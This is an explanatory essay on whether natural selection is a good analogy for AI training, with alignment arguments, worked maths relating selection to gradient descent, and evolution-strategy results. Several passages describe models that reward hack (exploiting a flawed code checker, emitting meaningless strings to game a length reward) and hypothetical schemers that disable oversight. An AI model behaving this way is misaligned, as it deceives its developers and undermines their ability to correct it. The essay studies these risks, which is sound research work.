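In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson argued on the blog *Overcoming Bias* about how fast AI might advance. In one post, Yudkowsky imagined two observers who have watched life on Earth from the start and are now looking at the first humans. One doubts that humans can invent complex machinery quickly, because natural selection has always needed immense amounts of time to produce it. Yudkowsky thought that people who expect AI to advance at the pace of past technology make the same mistake. Humans also advanced without being able to redesign their own brains, whereas an AI could rewrite its own program, and the improved program might be better at making further improvements.

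Hanson accepted that growth had sped up before. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people foraged, every 1,000 years when they farmed, and every 15 years after industry arrived. He thought another change of that size could bring the doubling time down to weeks. But he expected the gains to spread through a whole economy, as earlier gains had, because most useful discoveries don't stay with one inventor for long. So the dispute was mainly over whether a single system could get far ahead of the rest of the world.

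Point 15 of *AGI Ruin* adds a warning about testing. By Yudkowsky's rough dating, farming began about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year expansion of human abilities, and people kept having large families. Contraception came at the very end, along with many other inventions. An observer at almost any time in those 50,000 years would have found humans reproducing much as selection favoured. Selection has had no time to respond to contraception, since even a useful genetic variant usually takes hundreds of generations to spread.

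Nate Soares is the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he combined the inferences about goals and speed. He expects that at some point an AI's abilities will begin to carry over to fields far from its training, such as physics and bioengineering, but that the good behaviour its training produced will not. He calls this the sharp left turn. He also uses humans as his example. When people became able to work out how eating affects their fitness, they did not start eating for the sake of fitness. They invented condoms, and they would fight anyone who tried to take away their enjoyment of food.

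*AGI Ruin* later offers a reason why abilities should carry over better than goals. A system with a false belief makes predictions that fail, and in any setting those failures can correct it. But a system can reach an unintended goal repeatedly without meeting any failure. That seems right, though people can also correct a system if they notice the problem and can still change it. The sharp left turn is therefore much more dangerous if the jump is abrupt.

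The sudden rise in human capabilities may be a poor guide to how abruptly AI capabilities would rise. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope thinks the human jump happened because people became able to pass substantial knowledge to their successors, whereas almost everything an individual learned had previously been lost when it died. He thinks AI developers have already made that change, since they use their computing power to train one large model rather than millions of small, short-lived ones.

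### Working designs that nobody understands

The inference about understanding is the simplest of the three:

1. Natural selection keeps what works, with no model of why it works.
2. It nevertheless produced human brains, which scientists still understand only in part.
3. Gradient descent also finds parameters that work without explaining why they do.
4. So engineers can produce a capable mind without knowing how it works or what it wants.

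In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares call AI systems "grown, not crafted". As Kraus (2025) recounts in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, they compare engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but have hardly any idea how its DNA will affect its behaviour. In this comparison, engineers know just as little about what billions of parameters will do together. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, from the book's online supplement, concludes that the people who build AI play the role of natural selection, not of an engineer.

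In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue, an optimist and a pessimist about AI dispute how complete this ignorance is. The optimist points out that researchers can explain why residual connections, which let signals skip some of a network's layers, make deep networks easier to train. The pessimist replies that this explains the training, not the program it produces. The optimist's other example is harder to dismiss because it concerns what a network learned. Researchers trained a network on modular arithmetic (the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 is 2) and confirmed by examining its insides that it had learned an algorithm for modular addition.

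Engineers can see without the evolution analogy that large models are hard to understand. Evolution adds an example of blind search producing general intelligence. The inference about understanding also makes the one about goals more worrying, because engineers who could read a system's goals could catch inner misalignment before releasing it.

### Ice cream and sucralose

Chapter 4 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is the best-known recent version of the inference about goals. In it, two aliens, Klurl and Trapaucius, watch apes on the savannah and try to predict what their descendants will want. They could work out that the descendants will crave energy-rich fat and sugar, and perhaps salt. But raw bear fat with honey and salt flakes would fit that prediction at least as well as ice cream does, as the blog post *And it was surprisingly good* explains. The aliens would also struggle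 to predict sucralose, which tastes like sugar but supplies almost no energy.

In an informal test, the post's author served rendered bear fat with honey and salt to other writers at a residential blogging programme. About ten people tried it, and six filled in a survey. On average, they rated the snack 8.5 out of ten, the same score they gave ice cream from memory. Three people preferred ice cream, two preferred the snack, and one scored them equally. People who volunteer to eat bear fat are not a representative sample, but their answers suggest that the aliens' prediction of what humans would enjoy was not bad. The aliens would still have failed to predict what humans manufacture, although one commenter thought they would have done better if they had spent five minutes considering how hard it is to farm bears.

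The book applies the example to AI by pointing to the effect of technology on people. Soares told the Clearer Thinking podcast that a small difference between what people pursued and what was good for them became large once they had invented fast food and Oreos. He expects the helpfulness of current AI systems to break down in a similar way. The book warns that an obedient young AI might later invent "its own sucralose version of subservience" (quoted in Hanson, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, 2025). For instance, a system that liked satisfied users might come to prefer simulated users who are satisfied by everything.

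The supplement explains why training would instil such a liking. Selection gave squirrels an instinct to hoard nuts rather than an understanding of winter, and training likewise tends to find whatever mechanism most easily improves the score. The training data may also fit two different targets, such as helping people and getting them to say it helped.

Sucralose is an odd example, however. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* points out that too much sugar makes people obese and less fertile, so a sweetener without calories moves them closer to what selection favoured. No one fails to have children because of an endless appetite for sucralose, either. The example does show that people want the taste and not the calories, but it doesn't show that satisfying such a want in a new way must do harm. Contraception is a much better example of a large loss of fitness.

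### What corresponds to what

All these arguments match parts of evolution to parts of training:

| In evolution | Supposed counterpart in training | Disputed? |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | **Yes.** Other candidates are the engineers' choice of network design, and selective breeding |
| Inclusive fitness | The training objective | **Yes.** Selection may have had many targets, such as mating and avoiding disease |
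| The genome | The network's parameters | **Yes.** Genes build a brain that then learns, while parameters determine behaviour directly |
| The ancestral environment | Training data and tasks | No, though their contents differ greatly |
| Human desires | The trained system's goals | **Yes.** A network may have ready-made responses and no goals |
| Learning and culture | The AI's own learning and research | **Yes.** Ordinary training may be the closer match |
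| The modern world | Use after training, with new options | No |

The top row matters most because the others largely depend on it. *Natural selection vs gradient descent* notes that selection shaped the brain's layout and learning rules, and the brain then learned from experience. On that view, gradient descent corresponds to a person's learning, and selection to the engineers' choice of architecture. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* instead compares training a model for a particular task to breeding animals for a particular task.

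The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* makes an argument about inclusive fitness similar to the one Sotala made with his pale moths. If selection targets particular traits, it optimised people to mate, hunt, gather, win allies and avoid disease. People still want to do most of those things, so the gap between what selection targeted and what it produced looks much smaller.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not think a genome closely matches an AI's parameters. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, they observe that the results of natural selection had to fit into about 750 megabytes of DNA, much of it repetitive, while gradient descent adjusts billions or trillions of parameters directly. They think the limit on DNA favoured real friendliness, because a gene for being a good friend is a simple way to make an animal that looks like one. A large network has room to learn what friendly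 people say in every kind of conversation without becoming friendly. They use the similarities between the two processes to argue that an AI's goals will differ from its training objective, and the differences to argue that those goals will be less humane than ours. These arguments are consistent, but the differences might also give engineers more control than there was in natural selection.

### A possible gap and a catastrophic one

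On a weak reading, evolution shows that a trained mind's goals *can* differ from the training objective, so nobody should assume that they match. On a strong reading, we should expect a catastrophic difference by default. Yudkowsky and Soares hold the strong view about any superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost every mental task, that developers build with methods like today's. The human example supports the weak reading directly, but the strong one needs at least four more premises:

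- Engineers cannot choose data and rewards that keep the difference small.
- The difference does more damage as the system gains abilities and options.
- Most of the goals that the system might have leave no room for people.
- The system becomes too powerful to stop before anyone finds the problem and corrects it.

Critics have mostly attacked the claim that engineers can't control the result. *Review of If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* calls the step from sugar and ice cream to AI preferences "barely justified", and *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* says that the book offers no theory that data could refute. The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* agrees that a designer who hasn't thought about the selection pressures may get cannibal beetles or bullying hens, but believes that careful designers can predict a good deal. Aliens who studied early humans could have foreseen that civilised people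 would care about sex, sugar and fun. They could have predicted this much and still been surprised by the details of ice cream, so the example doesn't settle how much engineers will be able to predict.

Human history gives better support to the premise about new abilities, but new behaviour need not be worse behaviour. People eradicated smallpox in the 1970s with methods no forager could have imagined. Their motives, such as curiosity, pity and the fear of death, were old, and a forager who had lost a child to disease would probably have approved. Such abstract motives lead to quite different actions as knowledge grows, because people reason about how to satisfy them. An AI that shared our motives could surprise us just as much with actions we would welcome.

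So it matters how likely an AI is to share our motives. *Human Values Are Contingent* argues that kindness arose by a series of accidents. Our ancestors predicted each other by using their own brains as models, and as a side effect they felt some of what they modelled, which is why people wince when they see someone drop a rock on a toe. A network that starts with nothing like a human brain can't predict people this way. The pessimist in the dialogue imagines that a survivable future might require 100 bits of precision in an AI's goals, in which case a random goal would be suitable about once in 10³⁰ tries. But no one has measured how many bits are needed, and training doesn't pick goals at random. The optimist suspects that an approximate match would preserve much of what people value.

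Hanson objects that the argument proves too much. Our own descendants will also change through selection and training, in ways we can't foresee, and will become far more powerful than whoever has not changed. By the same reasoning, they should lose everything of value and kill whoever has not changed. A commenter on his review answers that valuable things survive because people who care about them deliberately pass them on, just as a car engine survives a redesign by competent engineers but not random changes to its blueprint. This is a good answer where someone guides the change, but nobody guides much of cultural change, so anyone who relies on it should worry about human drift as well. Hanson also doubts that all our influence must come early, since people might keep rewarding or penalising AI behaviour for a long time.

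Kraus makes a similar point about the last premise, that there is a clean break between systems weak enough to study safely and systems strong enough to defeat humanity. With such a break, methods that worked on the weak systems may fail on the strong ones, with no second chance. Yudkowsky and Soares don't make clear why they expect this break. Kraus suggests that they may be thinking of how human intelligence pulled away from that of chimpanzees. If so, the strong reading of the inference about goals depends on the inference about speed.

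### Which motives would training favour?

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, of the AI-safety organisation Redwood Research, try to say more about what would motivate an AI. Their behavioural selection model, published in 2025, uses the logic of selection without relying on the history of any species. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up, describes how the model traces the effects of cognitive patterns, which are parts of an AI's internal processing that influence its actions. A pattern's actions in training have consequences, such as a high reward, that affect how much influence the pattern has in deployment, when people use the system. To predict an AI's motives, one asks which patterns would act in training in ways that cause training to select them.

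Suppose an AI writes programs for 100 exercises and gets a reward whenever an automatic checker passes its work. It can solve 70 of them honestly. In 20 others the checker has a flaw and will pass a program that merely prints the expected answers. A pattern that always works honestly earns 70 rewards, while one that also exploits the flaws earns 90, so training favours exploitation. The follow-up describes three kinds of pattern that would do this:

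- A **fitness-seeker** wants reward, or influence in deployment, for its own sake.
- A **schemer** wants something else in the long run and earns reward so that it will still have influence later.
- A **kludge** has a collection of narrower wants that worked in training, such as making tests pass and flattering the user.

All of them earn 90, so the engineers cannot tell from the rewards which one they have. Outside training they may behave very differently. A schemer might disable oversight when it gets the chance, and a capable fitness-seeker might find new ways to secure its reward. According to the follow-up, a kludge is unlikely to pursue highly unprecedented strategies competently. Humans are kludges in this scheme, though a few of the keenest sperm donors may be fitness-seekers. Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, expect even a mind with a messy collection of drives to bring about catastrophe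 once it is intelligent enough.

The model explains why good behaviour in training is weak evidence of good motives, without assuming anything about apes. But when several patterns score equally well, something other than selection must determine which one emerges, such as which one training happens to reach first. The follow-up also acknowledges that the model leaves out what an AI might conclude by reflecting on its own motives, which could be the main influence on them. The model also leaves out culture. People get much of what they want from other people rather than from their genes, and AI systems that could remember, keep learning and communicate with each other might likewise acquire new motives after training.

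## How close is gradient descent to natural selection mathematically?

In the inferences from evolution, gradient descent always takes the place of natural selection. One objection is that selection keeps the blind variations that do well, whereas gradient descent calculates in advance which change will help. The two look much more alike when we calculate how far each moves a trait or a parameter in one step.

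### One number, one step

Suppose a heritable number, θ, varies in a large population of organisms that reproduce asexually. Its values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 0.01, so a typical individual is about 0.1 from the mean. The natural logarithm of an individual's fitness is −½(θ − 3)² plus a constant, which doesn't affect relative fitness. Fitness is therefore highest at θ = 3, far above the values in the population. An individual at 0.1 leaves about 34 per cent more offspring than one at 0, and one at −0.1 leaves about 26 per cent fewer.

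Selection multiplies the number of individuals at each value by their fitness. Here the result is another bell curve, with mean 3/101 (0.0297) and variance 1/101 (0.0099), so the average moves by about 0.03 in one generation.

Now let θ be the only parameter of a network, and let the loss be ½(θ − 3)², which is the log fitness with its sign reversed. At θ = 0 the slope of the loss is −3. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the slope by a number called the learning rate and subtracts the result from θ. With a learning rate of 0.01, the first step moves θ from 0 to 0.03.

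The two results agree because the population's variance corresponds to the learning rate. In the Price equation, the effect of selection is the covariance of fitness and the trait. This covariance equals the trait's variance times the slope of the straight line that best predicts fitness from the trait.

The variance matters here, rather than the typical distance from the mean, because when the spread is smaller, the fitter individuals have a smaller advantage and are also closer to the mean. If two equal groups at 0.1 and −0.1 replace the bell curve, the upper group leaves 1.8 times as many offspring as the lower one, and the average rises to 0.029. If the groups are at 0.01 and −0.01, the upper one leaves only 6 per cent more, and the average rises to 0.0003. A tenth of the spread therefore gives a hundredth of the response, and a population of identical individuals has a learning rate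 of zero.

Selection also uses the variance up. In the example it fell from 0.0100 to 0.0099, and without new variation it would be down to 0.005 after a hundred generations. Mutation can restore it. If each offspring differs from its parent by a random amount with a variance of about 0.0001, the loss and the gain cancel and the population keeps its pace. The average value of θ then develops as follows:

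| Generations or steps | Selection without mutation | Selection with mutation | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 1.50 | 1.89 | 1.90 |
| 300 | 2.25 | 2.85 | 2.85 |

The match depends on small steps. If the variance and the learning rate were both 1, selection would move the average to 1.5 in one generation, while gradient descent would move it to 3 in one step.

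Another difference is that selection on one trait can change other traits correlated with it. Suppose a second trait, φ, has no effect on fitness but tends to be high in individuals with a high θ, with a covariance of 0.008. When selection raises the average of θ by 0.03, it also raises the average of φ by 0.008 × 3 = 0.024. Gradient descent on two separate parameters would leave φ unchanged, because the loss doesn't depend on it.

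### A formula for every optimiser

Frank extends the Price equation into a formula that covers both processes and many others:

Δθ = M**f** + **b** + ξ

Here θ can be a list of traits or parameters. The force, **f**, is the slope of performance with respect to each of them. The metric, M, is a table of numbers that converts the force into a movement, possibly stretching, shrinking or turning it. The bias, **b**, is any systematic change that the current slope does not cause, and ξ is random noise with an average of zero.

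The last column of the table below describes Adam, one of the most widely used algorithms for training neural networks. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average of recent slopes and another of their squares.

| Term | Natural selection | Plain gradient descent | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | The variances and covariances of the traits | The learning rate, equal for all parameters | The learning rate divided by the recent typical size of each parameter's slope |
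| **f** | The slope of fitness on the traits | The slope of the loss, with its sign reversed | The same slope |
| **b** | Systematic differences between parents and offspring | None | Momentum, a push in the direction of earlier slopes |
| ξ | Drift and other chance effects | None, if each step uses all the data | Chance differences between small batches of examples |

Adam's metric can greatly change how far each parameter moves. If the slope for one parameter has been steady at 100 and the slope for another at 0.01, plain gradient descent moves the first parameter 10,000 times as far as the second, while Adam moves both by about the same amount. A population has no such adjustment. Its metric is whatever variation it contains, and as Frank notes, strong selection in one direction removes the variation needed for further progress in that direction.

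All three columns follow one formula, but this was almost guaranteed because the formula, like the Price equation, is what Frank calls "simply a notational partition of change" and not an empirical hypothesis. It also covers Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities using evidence. Hypotheses take the place of individuals, and the probability each hypothesis gave to the evidence takes the place of fitness. A forecaster who revises the chance of rain this way is doing the same arithmetic as natural selection, but nobody would expect the revised forecast to have goals. What a process produces depends on what fills the formula's four terms and on what the parameters control.

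### Following a slope without calculating it

A stronger kind of result starts from a definite procedure and proves that it behaves like gradient descent. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, did this for a simple form of neuroevolution, which means training a network by random mutation. The procedure repeats three steps:

1. Add a random number with mean 0 and variance σ² to every parameter.
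2. Measure the change in the loss, ΔU.
3. Keep the mutation if the loss has not risen. If it has risen, keep the mutation with probability e^(−βΔU), and otherwise go back to the old parameters.

The last step is the Metropolis rule, which physicists use to simulate particles. The number β sets how strictly the rule rejects harmful mutations. Whitelam and colleagues proved that when mutations are small, the parameters follow gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2, plus random noise with variance σ² per attempt.

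In the one-parameter example, let σ be 0.01 and β be 2. Starting from θ = 0, a mutation of +0.01 lowers the loss, so the rule always keeps it. A mutation of −0.01 raises the loss by 0.03, so the rule keeps it 94 per cent of the time. This asymmetry moves θ upwards by about 0.0003 per attempt on average, although the rule never calculates a slope. Gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2 = 0.0001 moves θ by the same amount.

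It does so very noisily: a typical mutation in this example is more than thirty times as large as the average progress per attempt, and the total progress takes about 1,100 attempts to match the random wandering. Whitelam and colleagues remove the noise by averaging over many independent runs, but the average can mislead when the loss has more than one low point. If half the runs end at −3 and half at 3, their average is 0, although no run ended there.

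The strictest version of the rule keeps a mutation only if the loss does not rise. On average, the parameters then follow what engineers call clipped gradient descent, in which they still move down the slope but at a speed that no longer depends on how steep it is.

The procedure leaves out much of natural selection. It repeatedly mutates a single network, so it has no population, no competition and no inheritance by several offspring. Whitelam and colleagues point out that more complicated schemes, such as those with populations of communicating networks, do not reduce to simple gradient descent. The match they prove is exact only as the size of mutations shrinks to zero, though they report seeing it in simulations with mutations of ordinary size, in both shallow and deep networks.

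### Starting from a population

In *Direct From Darwin*, Grimmer (2026) objects that biologists cannot learn anything about evolution from the Metropolis rule because it comes from physics. He also finds Frank's formula too permissive, because it sorts the parts of any algorithm into four terms without showing whether a population could behave that way. He therefore starts with a population and derives the algorithms from it.

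His organisms reproduce without sex, and their genotypes are lists of continuous numbers. In each generation, selection multiplies the number of organisms with each genotype by their fitness, and mutation then spreads their offspring out by random amounts with variance μ². If the genotypes start as a narrow bell curve with mean φ and variance V, they stay close to a bell curve, and the new mean and variance are

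φ′ = φ + (1/V − H)⁻¹ × (slope of log fitness)

V′ = (1/V − H)⁻¹ + μ²

where H is the curvature of log fitness. In the one-parameter example V is 0.01 and H is −1, so (1/V − H)⁻¹ is 1/101 and the mean moves by 3/101, as before. When the variance is small enough for the curvature not to matter, the first equation is simply gradient descent with learning rate V. When the curvature does matter, the equation matches a damped form of Newton's method, an older algorithm that takes shorter steps where the slope changes quickly.

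Over time, mutation can make the population too wide for these equations to hold. Grimmer therefore follows only part of it, a randomly chosen group whose genotypes form a narrower bell curve. The random choice shifts the mean, and this shift is his version of genetic drift. To a first approximation, the variance of the shift must be μ² minus the increase in the group's variance. If μ² is 0.0001 and the learning rate falls from 0.0100 to 0.0098 in one step, the noise in that step must have a variance of 0.0003. The rule also prevents the learning rate from rising by more than μ² per generation.

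Grimmer shows that, with noise of this kind added, stochastic gradient descent (which estimates the slope from small batches of data) and many approximations to Newton's method are valid simulations of his population. Adam is not, because its momentum can carry the parameters across flat ground, where no variant is fitter than any other, and a population has no such momentum. Grimmer replaced the momentum with a term that only amplifies the current slope along previously successful directions. On a standard test with a narrow, curving ridge, both Adam and the altered version made good progress, while gradient ascent with the small steps his theory allows mostly wandered at random.

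Grimmer's derivation is closer to biology than the Metropolis procedure, but it leaves out much of what made selection complicated in earlier sections. Fitness in his model can't depend on how common a type is, which rules out the trees and the toxin-making bacteria. There is no sex, so no recombination. The person doing the calculation also has some choice over the learning rate. Grimmer calls the division into groups bookkeeping, and says that someone who chooses the shape of the groups to suit Newton's method isn't claiming that real populations have that shape. Working out what happened to the whole population means following many groups and weighting each by its accumulated fitness. His result shows that common optimisers can trace possible lineages within an evolving population, but not that the whole population moves as they do.

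### Evolution strategies

Engineers have also trained networks by methods that borrow from evolution directly. An evolution strategy keeps one set of parameters. In each round it makes many copies with small random changes and scores each copy. It then adds up the random changes, each multiplied by its copy's score, and moves the parameters in the resulting direction. In the one-parameter example, take two copies at 0.1 and −0.1, and use log fitness as the score. The scores are −4.205 and −4.805. Dividing the weighted sum by the number of copies and by the variance of the changes gives

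(0.1 × −4.205 + −0.1 × −4.805) / (2 × 0.01) = 3

which is exactly the slope of log fitness at 0.

With millions of parameters, a feasible number of copies gives only a very rough estimate of the slopes. Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017), in *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, measured the accuracy of such estimates on a network with about 3.3 million parameters that learned to recognise handwritten digits. Even with 10,000 copies per round, the correlation between the estimated and true slopes was only 3.9 per cent. After 2,000 rounds the network still classified 96.99 per cent of test images correctly, against 98.69 per cent for a network trained by ordinary gradient descent for as many steps. When Zhang and colleagues added random noise to the true slopes to reduce the correlation to the same level, ordinary training produced an almost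 identical learning curve.

They call the copies "pseudo-offspring" because none of them has descendants of its own. The algorithm merges them all into a single set of parameters before the next round, whereas no animal has thousands of parents. It also learns from the worst copies by moving the parameters away from them. Despite its name, an evolution strategy that makes small changes is therefore closer to noisy gradient descent than to a wild population.

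Until recently, most researchers assumed that such methods could not cope with large language models. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, adjusted all the parameters of seven models with between half a billion and eight billion parameters, using only 30 copies per round. The task was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. They compared the results with two standard reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and GRPO. GRPO has the model answer each question several times and reinforces the answers that earn more than the group's average. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by four of the models:

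| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO, 30 answers per question | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Across all seven models, the evolution strategy raised the score by an average of 36.4 percentage points, compared with 17.9 for PPO and 21.4 for GRPO. Every method evaluated the same total number of practice problems, but in most cases the evolution strategy needed less than a fifth of them to match reinforcement learning. It also uses less memory because it runs the model without working backwards through it to compute gradients.

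These results cover one kind of puzzle and come from the researchers who developed the method. They tuned the reinforcement-learning methods separately for each model but used the same settings for their own method throughout, which makes the comparison fairer to reinforcement learning. Still, the size of the lead may not carry over to other tasks. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on four tasks in turn, with 200 practice questions for each. The title of their paper, *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, describes evolution strategies and GRPO as equally accurate.

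Other researchers have worked on reducing the computation needed to use many copies. A single layer of a language model may contain a table of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters, so changing each one separately at random takes nearly 17 million random numbers per copy. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) and its successor *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) are about low-rank methods, which build the whole table of changes from a few pairs, each a column multiplied by a row. One pair needs only 8,192 random numbers.

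### A test for reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the engineers did not intend. Qiu and colleagues tested for it by training a seven-billion-parameter model to give short answers. The reward depended only on how close an answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer. Asked to name a primary colour, the model could earn the maximum reward with "Red", but also with any other three characters.

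Some models trained with GRPO exploited this by producing short strings of meaningless symbols. This happened when the engineers applied little or no penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour, and stronger penalties prevented it. The models trained with the evolution strategy never did this, although they had no such penalty and earned similar rewards. They also stayed closer to the original model for a given reward.

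Qiu and colleagues suggest that an evolution strategy is less prone to reward hacking because it scores a population of slightly different networks. Suppose a hack earns a reward of 10 but works only when θ is within 0.1 of some value, while honest behaviour earns 9 whenever θ is within 1 of another value. If θ varies across the population with a standard deviation of 0.5, a population centred on the hack earns only 1.6 on average, while one centred on the honest behaviour earns 8.6. Biologists call a similar effect "survival of the flattest". When mutation rates are high, a genotype that tolerates mutations can beat a fitter but more fragile one.

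This explanation is still a hypothesis, and even if it is right, averaging over slightly altered copies of a model would protect only against fragile hacks. If a model earned reward by flattering its users, and the altered copies flattered them just as well, the averaging would not help. The evidence is also limited, since the test used one model and one simple reward, with four runs for each setting.

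### What the shared rule implies about goals

Calculating the slope helps a process improve its score faster, but it doesn't make the resulting mind care about the score. Natural selection also moves a population up the slope of fitness, at least on average and for small steps, and it produced people who don't pursue fitness. This refutes the objection that gradient descent must hit its target because it calculates where to go.

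The force **f** is zero for any change that doesn't affect fitness or reward. Suppose a number φ determines which of two goals a cleaning robot has, as with the robots Hubinger and colleagues imagined. If the robot behaves the same in training with either goal, the loss has no slope in φ, so the force can't push the robot towards one or the other.

The other terms and the starting point determine what happens to φ. If φ is a separate parameter, plain gradient descent leaves it at its initial value. In a population where φ varies together with a useful trait, selection for that trait also changes φ, as in the example with a covariance of 0.008. Drift changes φ at random. Two processes with the same rule and the same score can therefore end with different goals.

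Real networks have no single parameter for a goal, and most of their parameters affect many behaviours at once. A step that improves one behaviour usually changes others too, much as selection on one trait changes the traits that vary with it. If J is the table of how much each behaviour changes with each parameter, the coupling between behaviours is J multiplied by its transpose (J with its rows and columns swapped). This product has the same role as the covariance among traits. So we should expect networks, like animals, to acquire some unrewarded tendencies along with rewarded ones. But which ones a network acquires depends on its structure and earlier training, and we can infer little about them from the ones humans acquired through evolution.

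We also can't tell from the rule whether the product will have goals at all. Fitting a straight line to data by gradient descent uses the same rule and produces two numbers, a slope and an intercept. Natural selection has produced ferns as well as people. Whether a system makes plans depends on what kind of system its parameters define and on what it had to do to score well, and the equations specify neither.

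## Do the differences between evolution and AI training undermine the inference?

Natural selection changes genes, while training changes the parameters that determine a network's behaviour. Most objections to the evolution analogy start from this difference, but they do not all undermine the same inference.

### Genes build a learner

Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, agrees in a reply to *Natural selection vs gradient descent* that evolution mostly designs an algorithm for learning within a lifetime. Evolution could hardly do otherwise, because the human genome holds about six billion bits and a brain has something like 100 trillion connections, which leaves about one bit for every 17,000 connections.

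Pope concludes that human evolution is not an example of a system that behaves well in training and badly afterwards. Brains keep learning throughout life, so a forager's child and a city child are separate training runs of the same learning system on different data. If engineers trained one copy of a network on French and another on Japanese, we would not say the second had forgotten French. The founders of Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, make a related point in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, comparing evolution to training an algorithm that in turn trains a network. We would expect the final network to surprise whoever designed the outer algorithm, but we can infer little from that about a network that engineers train directly.

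The separate-runs argument works well for things people learn from those around them, such as languages and fashions. It works less well for wants that depend little on upbringing. A male jewel beetle can try to mate with a beer bottle without having grown up around bottles. People can also change their behaviour during a single "training run". The women who first took the contraceptive pill in the early 1960s had grown up without it. Their brains had kept learning, as Pope would point out, but an old desire combined with a new option led to fewer children. This is close to what AI-safety writers fear from a trained system that gains new abilities.

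Pope's argument does weaken any inference about AI from the *size* of the gap between fitness and human desires. Natural selection could influence those desires only through a few innate rewards and a general ability to learn. Training adjusts the whole network, so the corresponding gap in AI might be much smaller.

But controlling every parameter isn't the same as controlling goals. A LessWrong commenter on the Mechanize essay objected that however finely training adjusts the network, the training data are consistent with many possible goals, as with the cleaning robots. The basic inference about goals depends only on this point, so it still holds, though human history is weaker evidence for it than its supporters claim.

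The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds the idea of separate training runs worrying for another reason. If the result depends heavily on each run's data and conditions, developers who keep changing both cannot assume that the next system will turn out like the last. This is a good reason to test every new system, though it does not show that the tests will go badly.

### Why human abilities jumped

The inference about speed relies on the sudden growth of human abilities after knowledge began to accumulate. Pope, writing in April 2023, explained this growth by comparing two rates of learning. Suppose a brain makes two updates per second and a generation lasts 20 years. Then

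2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion

updates take place in one brain for each step of natural selection. In most species, he says, death wipes out the results. If human culture preserves even one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns, it still preserves the equivalent of about 126,000 updates, so culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than genes.

The estimate assumes that one brain update is worth at least as much as one generation of selection. Pope thinks it is probably worth more, but many updates record only short-lived details, such as where someone left a basket, while selection changes many genes at once across a whole population. The figure of one part in 10,000 is also an assumption. If culture kept only one part in a billion, the two rates would be about equal. Culture is still faster than selection, because people went from the first farms to spacecraft in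 about 500 generations, but the calculation does not measure how much faster.

Pope infers that a jump could happen in AI for the same reason only if a developer did three things:

1. Deliberately create a learning process inside the system, with a training objective of its own that makes no reference to what people want.
2. Give it billions of times as much optimisation power as the outer process has.
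3. Let it run with no supervision or intervention from the outer process.

He compares this to fitting a car with landmines for hubcaps. In his parable, a firm called EVO-Inc. did that, and its cars sometimes exploded. Other carmakers should avoid landmines, but they need not conclude that cars in general tend to explode.

Developers have tried nesting one learning process inside another, and the imbalance in computation between the two was small. Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, a method for preparing a network to learn new tasks quickly, used 10 to 40 times more computation in the inner process than in the outer one. A later paper, *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, got about the same performance after removing nearly all the inner computation. Developers also don't have much wasted learning to recover from earlier models. If each new model uses ten times the computation of the one before,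 all its predecessors together used only about 11 per cent as much as it does.

Mowshowitz thinks Pope demands too close a parallel. Evolution did nothing deliberately, so he sees no reason an AI developer would have to. He also thinks AI systems that help with AI research, or collect their own training data, are quite similar to people who improve how they teach their children. Pope replied that his conditions apply only to a jump with the same cause as the human one. He accepts that AI could advance quickly in either of the ways Mowshowitz mentions, but expects such an advance to be less abrupt and easier to study beforehand.

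Their disagreement over whether the human jump is evidence at all comes down to a probability. Suppose you think there is a 10 per cent chance that learning systems have a general tendency to jump in ability, and that with such a tendency the human jump was certain. The effect of learning that it happened depends on how likely it was without the tendency:

| Chance of the human jump without a general tendency | Your new estimate of the tendency |
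|---|---|
| 1% | 92% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 100% | 10% |

Pope believes that the bottom row is right, because culture made the jump almost inevitable once culture could accumulate. Mowshowitz asks us to imagine that civilisation had instead developed steadily over millions of years and that people mostly pursued genetic fitness. He thinks we would surely worry less about AI in that case, so the actual history should make us worry more. Pope answers that such a world is close to impossible and would contradict his whole understanding of how learning systems gain abilities.

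Jan Kulveit, another AI-safety researcher, doubts that anyone understands the human jump well enough to put its probability near 100 per cent. Other animals also pass on more than genes, as when the young imitate their parents or beavers leave dams behind. In two regions of a monkey's cortex, about a tenth of the neurons respond both when the monkey makes a hand movement and when it sees another make it, which could help it learn by imitation. Kulveit asks why selection had not exploited the passing on of knowledge long before, if the benefits were so enormous.

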